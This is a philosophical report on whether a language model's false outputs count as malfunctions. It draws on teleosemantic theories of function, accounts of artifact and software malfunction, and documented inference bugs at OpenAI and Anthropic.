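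Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an imaginary animal, the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them detect red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red causes in a kimu means that there are no snorf here, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Pietroski finds it more plausible that the state simply means red. Millikan accepts her theory's odd result and replies that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent anything as food, since it cannot see that something is nutritious.

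But Neander's theory covers only the senses. A thought about tomorrow is not a response to tomorrow, so a producer's responses can't fully explain what thoughts represent, and the same is true of most sentences. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory does not sharply divide producers from users, because many systems are too interconnected to divide that way. It applies to a system that brings about some result from varied inputs and in varied conditions, where selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that behaviour. The system's inner states must also correlate with features of the world, or mirror their structure, in a way that the system can exploit. Shea assigns contents in a similar way to Millikan, so his theory also allows a system that is working properly to misrepresent. It also allows functions that come from design, so it is not restricted to living things.

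Some philosophers accept that the frog's signal has no definite content. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether the frog that snapped at the dirt made an error. The same difficulty could affect any attempt to infer a language model's function from its training, because the probable continuation of a text and the true one are often the same words.

### Following one rule and failing at another

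Millikan's best illustration of error without malfunction is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't chase a female directly but turns onto a course that should intercept her. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, so a simple rule gives the right turn:

turn = angle of the image on the retina − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

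An image 60° off centre that moves at 100° per second gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°.

Millikan calls this a proximal rule, because it concerns only what happens on the fly's retina. Following it is a means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it". Whether the male follows the proximal rule depends almost entirely on whether his internal mechanisms are working, but following the distal rule also depends on the wind, the target's speed and whether the target is a female. Males set off after pebbles and distant birds. A male that chases a pebble may compute his turn perfectly and still fail to fulfil one of his biological purposes, because earlier males had descendants only by catching females. Millikan concludes that "all biological devices are fallible devices, even when normal and healthy".

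Someone who watched hoverflies might propose a third rule, that a male's function is to chase anything that takes up about half a degree of his retina. This describes males' behaviour more accurately than the distal rule does. But chasing birds has never helped a hoverfly reproduce, so it does not explain why hoverflies that chase things exist. Premise 2 of the argument about language models needs similar care. A model may always produce probable text, but that description may still leave out what the model is for.

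Millikan also imagines a constraint on the fly's wiring that leaves every normal male unable to react to images moving in one direction at 500° to 510° per second. If a female passed at that speed, every healthy male would stay where he was and so fail to follow the rule. This would be a design flaw, like the blind spot in the human eye.

Learning can go wrong in a healthy animal too. A rat that falls ill after eating will avoid anything that tastes like its last meal. If it eats soap and then catches an unrelated infection, it learns a rule against eating anything that tastes like soap, even if soap is harmless to rats. The rat's learning mechanism has worked as it should, but the rule it produced is useless. In Millikan's earlier paper on functions, this can happen to anything that gets its function from whatever produced it. When the producer works in conditions that aren't normal for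 it, its product may be unable to do its job.

Human speech follows the same pattern. Proximal rules govern when a person's evidence entitles her to say something. They serve distal rules, such as saying "It is snowing in Atlanta" only when it is snowing in Atlanta. A careful speaker with good but misleading evidence follows the proximal rule but breaks the distal one. People can also share distal rules without sharing proximal ones. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, spoke English but relied on very different evidence from most speakers. So the unusual way a language model arrives at its sentences, from patterns in text, does not by itself rule out that its function is to tell the truth.

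A language model whose function is to tell the truth could likewise produce a falsehood without malfunctioning, so step 4 of the argument, that a false output need not be a malfunction, does not depend on premise 2. Neander's theory allows fewer such cases than Millikan's, but illusions are enough to make the point. Neither theory supports Bergstrom and West's stronger claim that a fabricated falsehood is never a malfunction, because the brain-damaged frog's false signals are due to a malfunction.

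### Errors with and without blame

John Haugeland denied that a biological theory can allow for mistakes by a healthy animal. He imagined birds that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and that avoid the yellow ones. He saw no grounds for saying that a healthy bird that rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly has mistaken it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can only mean whatever normally triggers it.

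Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, answers that the bird did make a mistake. It uses yellow as a sign of poison, behaves as if there were poison in front of it, and may go hungry as a result. This answer assumes, as Millikan does, that a signal's use determines its content. On Neander's theory, the bird's signal would presumably mean only that something yellow is there, and Haugeland would be right that the bird made no mistake about this butterfly.

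Toribio's larger point is that misrepresentation comes in two kinds, and that neither is the same as malfunction. Suppose someone falls on the steps outside her house. If the cause was arthritis, her body malfunctioned and she misrepresented nothing. If an optical illusion made her see ten steps where there were twelve, she misrepresented the steps although her eyes and brain were working properly. Toribio calls this "mindless" misrepresentation, an error for which nobody could hold her responsible. (A malfunction can also cause misrepresentation, as when a neural accident produces double vision.)

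She illustrates the other kind, which she calls full-blooded misrepresentation or cognitive error, with a trained logician named Joe. He knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Nothing in Joe is broken, but he should have done better, and anyone could ask him for his reasons and show him where they fail.

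Toribio compares the distinction with one in criminal law. In Sudan, a man named Ngok Keir heard noises in a field, thought a monkey was raiding it, and threw his spear, killing a woman who was harvesting grain. The court found him not guilty because monkeys did raid those fields and he had not known that she was a human being. He was sane but had made a terrible, though excusable, mistake.

In her view, teleological theories explain mindless errors but not Joe's. They define getting things right as success in some practical task, such as foraging, whereas Joe's assertion is false even if he never has anything to do with St. Louis. This is a serious objection to them as theories of human thought, but it matters less for false outputs, because neither kind of misrepresentation requires a malfunction. If "Sydney" in case 1 is a misrepresentation, it seems to be a mindless one. An assistant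 that stated Joe's premises and drew his conclusion would look more like Joe, but it would share his kind of error only if someone could hold it responsible for its reasoning. Even then, its responsibility would not settle whether it had malfunctioned.

### Sentences have functions too

A language model produces strings of public words, and on Millikan's theory words have functions of their own. People keep using a word or grammatical form because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. If declarative sentences never gave hearers true beliefs, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers would have little reason to keep producing them. So the declarative form has the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. A declarative sentence does this much as a bee dance guides other bees, by corresponding to a state of affairs, which is the sentence's truth condition.

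A sentence gets this function from the history of its words and form, whatever the speaker has in mind, so the theory can be extended to language models. An ant crawling over a beach might trace a line that looks exactly like an English sentence, but this would be a coincidence, because the history of English plays no part in explaining the ant's path. Developers train a language model on a record of words that people used for particular purposes, and training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people used them. What the words are for helps explain where they appear in that record, and therefore why the model produces them. If that is right, the model's sentences belong to the same lineage as human ones and have the same functions.

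The argument's defenders want to exclude from the lineage the words of a much simpler program, one that picks each word by looking only at the word before it, because they think it captures too little of why people use words as they do. This exclusion is hard to defend. Counts of which word follows which also reflect what people use words for, and Millikan's conditions require only that something is a copy and that it exists because of what earlier copies did. It may be better to include the simpler program's words and add that it seldom combines them into a sentence.

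If the argument works, a sentence can fail at its function even though its generator has not malfunctioned. A false news report, for example, fails at its function of giving readers true beliefs, but the press that printed it has not malfunctioned. In case 1, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" fails in the same way, even if the only function of the base model that completed it is to produce probable text. This would explain why a false output seems wrong even to people who accept premise 2.

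The sentence has not malfunctioned either, at least as this report uses the word. Its grammar and spelling are correct. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would become false if the government moved to Perth, without any change in the sentence. Millikan also distinguishes speaking falsely from not knowing the language. In jackstraws, a player must pick up one straw without moving the others, and someone who fails may still know the rules. Similarly, a model that produces "Sydney" hasn't made a mistake in English, and more practice at English would not correct the error.

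Case 3 is harder for this view. The sentence about Sydney in the short story has the same declarative form as the one in case 1, so it seems to inherit the same function and fail to perform it. Most fiction would then be full of such failures. Millikan's defenders could reply that a sentence in a story also descends from a separate history of storytelling, which has continued because listeners enjoy stories.

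None of this gives the *model* a truth-directed function, any more than a news report gives one to the printing press. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give it one (see the section on post-training).

### Do the outputs mean anything?

The printing press comparison assumes that a model's output has a meaning and can therefore be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If they are right, the output in case 1 has no literal meaning and so isn't false.

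Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she believes a flying mammal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then generalise from this case, arguing that any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and that even in English, "boot" means footwear in Toronto and can mean part of a car in London. They think only a speaker's intentions can determine which conventions are in force. These intentions can be implicit, consisting merely in the way a speaker's concepts guide her speech, so a child can have them.

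Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their second premise on how the models work. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, and the model receives each one only as a number. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they argue that nothing in it registers that the numbers stand for words. They also point out that "bat" gets the same encoding whichever kind of bat is meant.

That last point is true only of the first step. The later layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, adjust the encoding of each word according to the words around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with a different encoding from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. This removes one reason to think that nothing inside the model could settle which bat is meant, though it doesn't prove that the model intends anything. Sita has an intention, which may override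 the context, but it doesn't follow that context and convention settle nothing when there is no intention.

Green replies more directly in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's term "phatic act" for producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, with or without understanding them. Someone who knows no Swahili but can tell its nouns from its verbs might say "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. What he says can be true or false even though he doesn't understand it. By contrast, dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. Actors also utter meaningful sentences without vouching for them, which may be the best comparison for case 3. Green's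 reply doesn't settle which meaning applies when a word has several usual ones, but it works well for "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen explain what a word refers to by the community it comes from. Suppose that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so her statement is false. Although she knows nothing else about Peano, her statement is about him because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model gets its names from such people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she decided to call her pet aardvark Peano, her use of the name would no longer refer to the mathematician. Lucy does need an intention to change what the name refers to, but it is less clear that she needs one to keep its usual reference.

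Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier, whose copies of a book have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, which preserve what the author wrote, but object that a model writes sentences no author wrote. On teleosemantics, however, a model needs to copy only words and ways of combining them, not whole texts, so a new sentence can have a truth condition, just as a bee's dance at a new angle can.

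In their last argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, training on them would produce exactly the same model, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. Someone who accepts a history-based theory can agree that the two models would be identical and still hold that their outputs mean different things, just as they can hold that Swampman's heart differs in function from the heart it duplicates.

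I think these replies refute the claim that *every* output is meaningless, though some outputs with ambiguous words may have no definite meaning.

Suppose Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. They accept that readers interpret a model's outputs as if a competent speaker had produced them, and gain true beliefs and even knowledge by doing so. They call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz", and they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. A system could therefore have the function of producing text that is true when readers interpret it in the natural way, and it could fail at that function without meaning anything. A bathroom scale has no communicative intentions, but it fails at its function if it shows 60 kilograms when a man of 90 kilograms stands on it.

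## When artifacts and software malfunction

To say whether a bathroom scale has malfunctioned when it shows 60 kilograms for a 90-kilogram man, we need to know what the scale is for and what state it is supposed to be in. Scales did not evolve by natural selection, so these standards must come from somewhere else.

### Where artifacts get their functions

The obvious view is that an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. As Vaccari describes such accounts, function links the designer's intention to the object, and a designed purpose separates an artifact from an accidental by-product of human action, such as a footprint. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held a similar view and applied it to malfunction in a 2009 paper. In her view, an artifact has its intended function even if it can't perform it, and malfunction is a real feature of broken things, not just a product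 of the concepts people apply to them.

In 1998 Beth Preston proposed that artifacts can get functions from a history of copying, much as organs do. Manufacturers keep making spoons because earlier spoons were good for eating with, so spoons are for eating with, whatever a particular manufacturer intends. Preston added Cummins's causal-role functions to cover uses without such a history, such as opening a paint tin with a spoon.

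Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from use. Engineers are often said to begin with a required function and then describe an object that performs it. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, argue that designing begins earlier, with the goals of users. Designers then develop a use plan, a series of actions by which users can reach a goal, usually with the help of an artifact. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, conclude that functions can't be the cornerstone of an account of what artifacts are. Functions still have a place in their theory, but they depend on plans. Roughly, boiling water is a function of the kettle, relative to its use plan, if three things hold:

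- people believe that the kettle can boil water and that this is part of why the plan works;
- they can justify these beliefs, for example from physics or from what the manufacturer tells them;
- the designers chose the kettle for this ability and passed the plan on to users.

The beliefs need to be justified but not true, so a kettle can have the function when its heating element has burnt out. (A repairer who *knows* that the element has burnt out no longer believes that the kettle can boil water, so the first condition may need loosening to cover what it could do once mended.)

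In another 2003 paper, Vermaas and Houkes set four tests for any theory of artifact functions. First, it should separate an artifact's few lasting, or "proper", functions from accidental ones. A telephone can hold a door open, but it isn't defective if the door swings shut. Second, the theory should allow an artifact to have a proper function that it cannot perform. Third, it should require some support for the claim that the artifact can do what it is for, so that a pebble doesn't count as a medicine just because someone wants it to be one. Fourth, it should give the right functions to new inventions. The first telephone was already for talking to people far away, even though no one had copied it yet.

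A theory based only on copying fails the test of invention, because the first telephone had no predecessors. Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that theories based on intention fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. If one person's intention can give a new object a proper function, it is unclear why the intention of someone who props a door open with a telephone can't do the same. Preston suspected that no theory could pass all four tests and recommended giving up the invention test to preserve the social side of artifact functions.

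Accidental functions can also become proper ones. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) gives the example of Tatsuo Horiuchi, who wanted to paint without buying brushes or graphics software, so he used the line and bucket tools in the spreadsheet program Excel. The technique spread, and Excel's developers eventually promoted it by improving the drawing tools. A history-based theory might find a similar change in chat assistants. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it had few predecessors that people had kept for answering questions well, whereas later assistants have many more.

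All these theories assume that a broken kettle is still a kettle. In 2011, Bjørn Jespersen and Massimiliano Carrara asked whether a malfunctioning artifact still belongs to its kind. They compared two readings of "malfunctioning": it could work like "skilful" in "skilful surgeon", so that a malfunctioning kettle is a kettle, or like "fake" in "fake banknote", so that it isn't. On both readings, the thing can't function as a kettle. People take broken kettles to be mended, and guarantees cover them, which favours the first reading, but the second is tempting for a kettle that a lorry has flattened.

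### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunctions into two kinds, one of which is *dysfunction*. An artifact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. But a well-made anti-aircraft missile can miss without dysfunctioning, and a cheap dart gun doesn't dysfunction just because an expensive one is more accurate.

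Suppose a company designs a pen so badly that every copy writes poorly on most kinds of paper. By this definition none of the pens dysfunctions, since each writes as well as its type allows. Floridi and colleagues are also reluctant to say that such pens function properly. Similarly, an assistant that invents a court decision, as in case 2, might be neither malfunctioning nor working properly, a possibility that people arguing about false outputs tend to overlook.

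An artifact *misfunctions* if it can do what it is for but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect. Certain Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. One gas oven cooked well but scorched the floor, because the manufacturer had left out a heat shield. An effect counts as avoidable only if comparable products without it are available and don't take extraordinary effort to provide. Petrol cars pollute the air but don't misfunction, because burning petrol always pollutes. As clean cars become cheaper, the same exhaust fumes could come to count as a misfunction.

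The camera seems to refute premise 1, since it malfunctioned while still taking pictures. One could answer that a camera is for taking pictures *without burning anyone*. Floridi and colleagues object that such a description would never end, because a camera should also not smoke, smell or interfere with other appliances. They treat these requirements as constraints on how the camera performs its function. A better defence of premise 1 appeals to the camera's parts, since its flash circuit was defective and failed at its own task. The oven had no defective part, so it had a design flaw but did not malfunction in the narrower sense that premise 1 needs.

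Even so, misfunction is a problem for anyone who relies on premise 2. Even if a language model is only for producing probable text, its falsehoods could still be misfunctions, like the scorched floor. For a base model, they may be closer to unavoidable side effects, like exhaust fumes, since people write false sentences and a good predictor has to allow for them. But some assistants state falsehoods less often than others, so some of these falsehoods must be avoidable, and more become avoidable as better assistants appear.

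### Identical copies

For software, Floridi and colleagues reach a surprising conclusion: it cannot dysfunction at all. Their argument relies on the distinction between a type, which is a kind or design, and a token, which is one example of it. Skype for Windows is a type, and the copy on a particular laptop is a token. The argument has four steps:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it does worse than one can expect of tokens of its type.
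2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so they do equally well on sound hardware.
3. If one copy does worse than the others, the hardware is to blame.
4. If every copy does badly, the fault lies in the design, and no copy falls short of it.

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but types a plus sign. Given 2 and 3, the program returns 5. Floridi and colleagues would judge it as an adding program, and it adds without error. If the fault is in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, they blame the compiler and then apply the same reasoning to it.

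Floridi and colleagues don't think that copies of a program can misfunction either. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* stopped several thousand computers from starting, because it used a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file that Windows needs to start up. Every copy of the patch was liable to do this, so there was no normal copy to compare a faulty one with. They accept that a type of program can misfunction in a loose sense, if a comparable program lacks the side effect. They imagine a version of Word that restarts whenever a user types some text, switches to a right-to-left language and indents, while OpenOffice Writer does not. But they attribute even this to a design error.

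If the standard for a program is the code that someone actually wrote, every program on sound hardware meets it. By this standard, a language model that states a falsehood is working correctly, and so was the patch that disabled thousands of computers. When Bergstrom and Ogbunu wrote that ChatGPT behaves as designed, they surely meant more than that it runs the code it was given.

The argument fits model weights (a model's parameters) unusually well, because a company trains a model once and then copies the resulting file of numbers to many servers. If the assistant in case 2 invents a decision, the copy on that server is no worse than the rest, because any other copy would assign the same probabilities. An unlucky random draw is like the missile that misses. So a faithful copy doesn't dysfunction by producing a falsehood, as long as we compare it only with other copies of the same model.

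We could also compare a language model with a broader kind, such as assistants in general. Floridi and colleagues grant that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one might say that the model dysfunctions as a *camera*. Likewise, a language model might fall short of what one can justifiably expect of an assistant, even though all its copies behave the same way.

Copies of a model can also go wrong. Suppose a storage fault changes some of the numbers in one file. If a malfunctioning thing of some kind is still a thing of that kind, the file is a damaged copy of the model, and it can malfunction. If not, the file is a different model, and its strange outputs are just what its own numbers imply. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one instruction, and lean towards attributing the fault to the hardware.

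De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument because it assumes that software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and programs take part in running it. They argue that its performance can therefore vary without a hardware failure or a design error. Buda and colleagues are not fully convinced. They object that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the *EVE Online* incident on the engineers of Windows, who didn't make it refuse a dangerous deletion, and that this only moves the blame from some software engineers to others.

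Engineers can check a conventional program against its specification, a statement of what the program should do. Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no such specification of its own because its function emerges from the training data, a feature of machine learning that the older debate didn't consider. They therefore treat the data, the training program and the trained model as a single system. A fault in the data or the training program is a design error in that system, and the trained model can make two further kinds of error.

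An error of prediction is a mismatch between the model's answer and the true one. Some such errors are inevitable, partly because the model learns only an approximation of the function F that relates inputs to answers. Besides, the true answer is

Y = F(X) + ε

where X is the input and ε stands for all the influences on Y that nobody has observed. Even a model that had learned F perfectly would sometimes be wrong. The formula applies to case 1 only if Y is the next word of some document. What a given author wrote after "The capital of Australia is" depends on facts that the model can't observe, such as whether the author was confused. The capital itself doesn't vary in this way.

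An error of justification is a right answer reached for the wrong reason. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because many of the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow. So we can't tell whether a model is working properly just from whether its output is true.

Buda and colleagues also consider a general test, on which a trained model miscomputes if its outputs are distributed too differently from some reference. They ask what the reference should be. It might be the training data, the world, or what the designers or users wanted. If "Sydney" follows those words in 20% of training documents, a model that produces it 20% of the time matches the training data but gets the geography wrong one time in five. The test makes the dispute over premise 2 precise, but someone still has to choose the reference.

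### Miscomputation

Philosophers of computing ask more narrowly when a machine computes *wrongly*. According to Gualtiero Piccinini, a system miscomputes if it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" until it has produced the correct output (quoted in Dewhurst 2020, *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*). Piccinini lists five standards for judging this: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, the machine as the manufacturer built it, correct programming and correct use. Fresco and Primiero (2013) conclude in *Miscomputation* that malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation. They distinguish errors of functioning, in which a physical part fails, from errors of design.

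That distinction goes back to Alan Turing. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, he contrasted errors of functioning, caused by mechanical or electrical faults, with errors of conclusion. His version bears directly on language models, because a machine makes an error of conclusion when it types out a false proposition. Turing saw no reason why a machine in perfect working order couldn't do this, and he expected any machine that drew conclusions by scientific induction to do it occasionally.

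Case 1 is an error of conclusion but not an error of functioning, because the model's arithmetic is correct and the software draws a token as it should. By Piccinini's standards, the model could be miscomputing only relative to what its designers intended or how people should use it.

Dewhurst argues that nothing is ever a miscomputation. If a component should switch on only when both of its inputs are on, but a physical change makes it switch on when either is, then in his view it now correctly follows the rule built into its altered structure. Tucker, in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, argues that a system miscomputes when its actual function (what it does) differs from its proper function (what it is supposed to do). The disagreement is mostly about the word "compute", because Dewhurst accepts that the altered component is malfunctioning.

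### Bugs and "issues"

*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry 2024) applies engineers' vocabulary to false outputs. It distinguishes hardware defects from software defects. Software has a *bug* when it does not run as its programmers intended. An *error* is a more general flaw in the software's development, and a bug may be the visible sign of one. An *issue* is any problem in developing or using software.

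They think that when ChatGPT gets a fact wrong, training probably failed to pick up the patterns needed for an accurate answer, and they assume that hardware defects and bugs are not usually responsible. They consider it misleading to call such a wrong answer an error, because no one could train a model on so much text, with limited resources for correcting it afterwards, and expect it never to be wrong. ChatGPT is "a system designed to work most of the time". Factual mistakes are therefore issues, which developers should try to reduce but need not eliminate before the product is used.

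Pantsar and Fabry reach this conclusion without premise 2. They hold that a chatbot *is* supposed to give factually correct answers, since post-training aims to make it accurate as well as fluent and harmless. So they accept that a typical falsehood falls short of what the chatbot should do, but deny that it is a breakdown. This seems more plausible than the view that the chatbot was never supposed to be accurate.

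Pantsar and Fabry's word "issue" is less helpful for identifying what went wrong, because it covers almost any problem. Although some mistakes are inevitable, a particular mistake may still be due to a defect. A factory that makes millions of kettles will inevitably sell a few defective ones. Pantsar and Fabry may be right to assume that bugs are rarely the cause, but they don't offer a count, and bugs can affect a chatbot for weeks before its developers identify them.

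### Two documented breakdowns

In February 2024, ChatGPT produced gibberish when routines miscalculated on certain configurations of graphics chips. Users could easily recognise this breakdown without looking up any facts. One user quoted in Popular Science wrote "I think I broke it?!" and added that he had been using it in his normal way. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m. on February 20, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning.

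The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were much harder to spot. Three of them overlapped:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of its requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the text. A few people who asked a question in English may have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.
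- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler. The software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, and under certain conditions this shortcut returned completely wrong results.

The third fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround for an earlier one. In December 2024, they had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had converted others to 32-bit numbers for speed, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding the faulty shortcut. Whether the new fault appeared depended on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so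 the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records it as resolved on September 17.

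Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the faulty shortcut's error on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. This suggests that engineers could distinguish a breakdown from other false outputs by running the same weights on a system known to be sound and comparing the probabilities. If a fault had dropped "Canberra" from consideration, the word would regain its probability on the sound system, but the invented court decision in case 2 would probably be as likely as before.

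The faulty numerical routine in case 4 malfunctions on nearly every account of what artifacts are for. Its designers intended it to calculate what the model's parameters specify. Engineers reuse such routines because earlier ones gave correct results, so its history of copying also gives it that function. The developers who build a chatbot on it have good reason to rely on its arithmetic, as the use-plan theory requires. Even someone who thinks the whole system is only for producing probable text should agree that it failed, because gibberish is very improbable under the model's parameters.

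Floridi and colleagues could object that this was a design error, because OpenAI's chips were not broken and every copy of the routine would have gone wrong on the same configuration. But a server together with its software is also an artifact. The affected servers did worse than others running the same model, so they dysfunctioned by Floridi and colleagues' own definition.

Anthropic's bugs are a problem for Bergstrom and West's claim that a fabricated falsehood is never a malfunction. Anthropic doesn't trace any particular false statement to them, but a fault that removes the most probable token can clearly cause one. Bergstrom and West could reply that "the language model" means only the parameters, which the bugs didn't change. That would protect their claim by narrowing it to a file of numbers, which produces no text until other software runs it.

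## Prediction as the function that pre-training gives

If a base model has a function, it most likely comes from pre-training, which lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The base model is therefore the best case for the strict reading of premise 2, that a language model's only function is to produce probable text.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

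The selected-effect theory requires a history of selection, but pre-training works by gradient descent, which doesn't obviously select anything. At each step, the software takes a batch of text and works out, for every parameter w, how the loss L would change if w rose slightly. Then it changes all the parameters at once:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software lowers a parameter if raising it would increase the loss, and raises it if that would reduce the loss. The software repeatedly revises the same single set of parameters.

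Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training is close enough to selection to create functions, because it preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. One example is AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. If a pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, further training will tend to preserve the parameters that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda". The effect of these parameters then explains why they are there, just as pumping blood explains why there are hearts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also describe training as selection through learning.

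Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. He thinks natural selection and learning both involve outputs that affect an environment, which then gives feedback. But a base model's predictions during pre-training don't affect the text. The software only compares them with the next token.

The more serious difficulty is that a single set of parameters has no competitors. On Garson's version of the theory, things can acquire functions by lasting as well as by reproducing, but only in a population whose members affect one another's chances of doing so. The alternatives that gradient descent avoids never exist, because the software only calculates that they would be worse. Individual parameters don't outlast one another either, because training changes their values but keeps all of them. Training therefore looks more like adjusting one thing than selecting among several.

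One could look for a population elsewhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people make many design and implementation choices when building an AI system. A company that trains several models and keeps the best predictor has selected something, but this explains very little about why that model's parameters have the values they do. Groups of parameters inside the network that could each correct the same error might also compete, though this would primarily give functions to parts of the model.

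It may be better to question whether a population is necessary. Suppose an engineer makes a hundred copies of a model with small random changes, keeps the copy with the lowest loss, and repeats this until the model predicts well. This is clearly selection. If it ended with the same parameters that gradient descent found using the same text and loss, it would be odd if only one of the two models had a function. People who accept that Swampman's heart has no function may also accept that only one of these models has one, but Swampman had no relevant history, whereas both models have their parameters because of how well earlier versions predicted.

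Nicholas Shea's theory, on which Butlin builds, avoids the problem by counting both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions, because both produce complex systems that can bring about a result reliably in varied conditions. Boorse's leaking hose is not such a system, so the theory can exclude it. The theory lists sources of functions more than it defines what a function is, but it covers gradient descent without treating it as a form of natural selection.

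Millikan's theory offers another way to argue that a language model has the function of predicting text. On her theory, a thing can have a derived function, which comes from whatever produced it. This answers an objection that Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, that her theory gives no functions to new traits that no selection process favoured, such as behaviour an animal has just learned. Engineers have kept and copied training software because it turned random parameters into good predictors. If that is what the software is for, then a model it produces has the derived function of predicting text, even if the model is the first of its kind and never had a rival.

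This seems the safest way to argue from a base model's history to something like premise 2, because the argument doesn't depend on whether gradient descent is selection. But if engineers kept the software partly because its models could answer questions, the derived function may include more than prediction.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that because AI systems are artifacts, their functions depend on what people design, deploy or use them for, not on their training history. The functions of a base model that nobody has deployed would then depend mainly on its designers' intentions. If a base model has no function from training or any other source, premise 2 is false of it, but it also can't malfunction.

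### Does prediction concern only words?

In 2021, Butlin argued that the function of the base model GPT-3 concerned only language. On his account, what a system needs to represent depends on what the whole system is for. A medical chatbot is for diagnosing patients, so it needs information about rashes and fevers, but GPT-3 is for continuing texts in likely ways, so it needs information only about words and their usual order.

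GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, and got 64.3% right on one test without seeing any worked examples. Butlin replied that likely strings of words correlate with facts. A model can name Richard I as the king of England before John just because sentences saying so are common, and for the same reason it should also repeat common misconceptions. In Butlin's view, people's use of GPT-3 to answer questions made no difference, because that use did not influence how GPT-3 was built.

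Butlin then changed his view of where functions come from. In 2021 he held that an artifact's proper function is the performance that its maker had in mind and that guided its production. On that view, it would matter if OpenAI had wanted GPT-3 for something besides prediction. In 2022 he held that the features of a trained system get their functions from learning, so the feedback in training matters rather than what OpenAI wanted.

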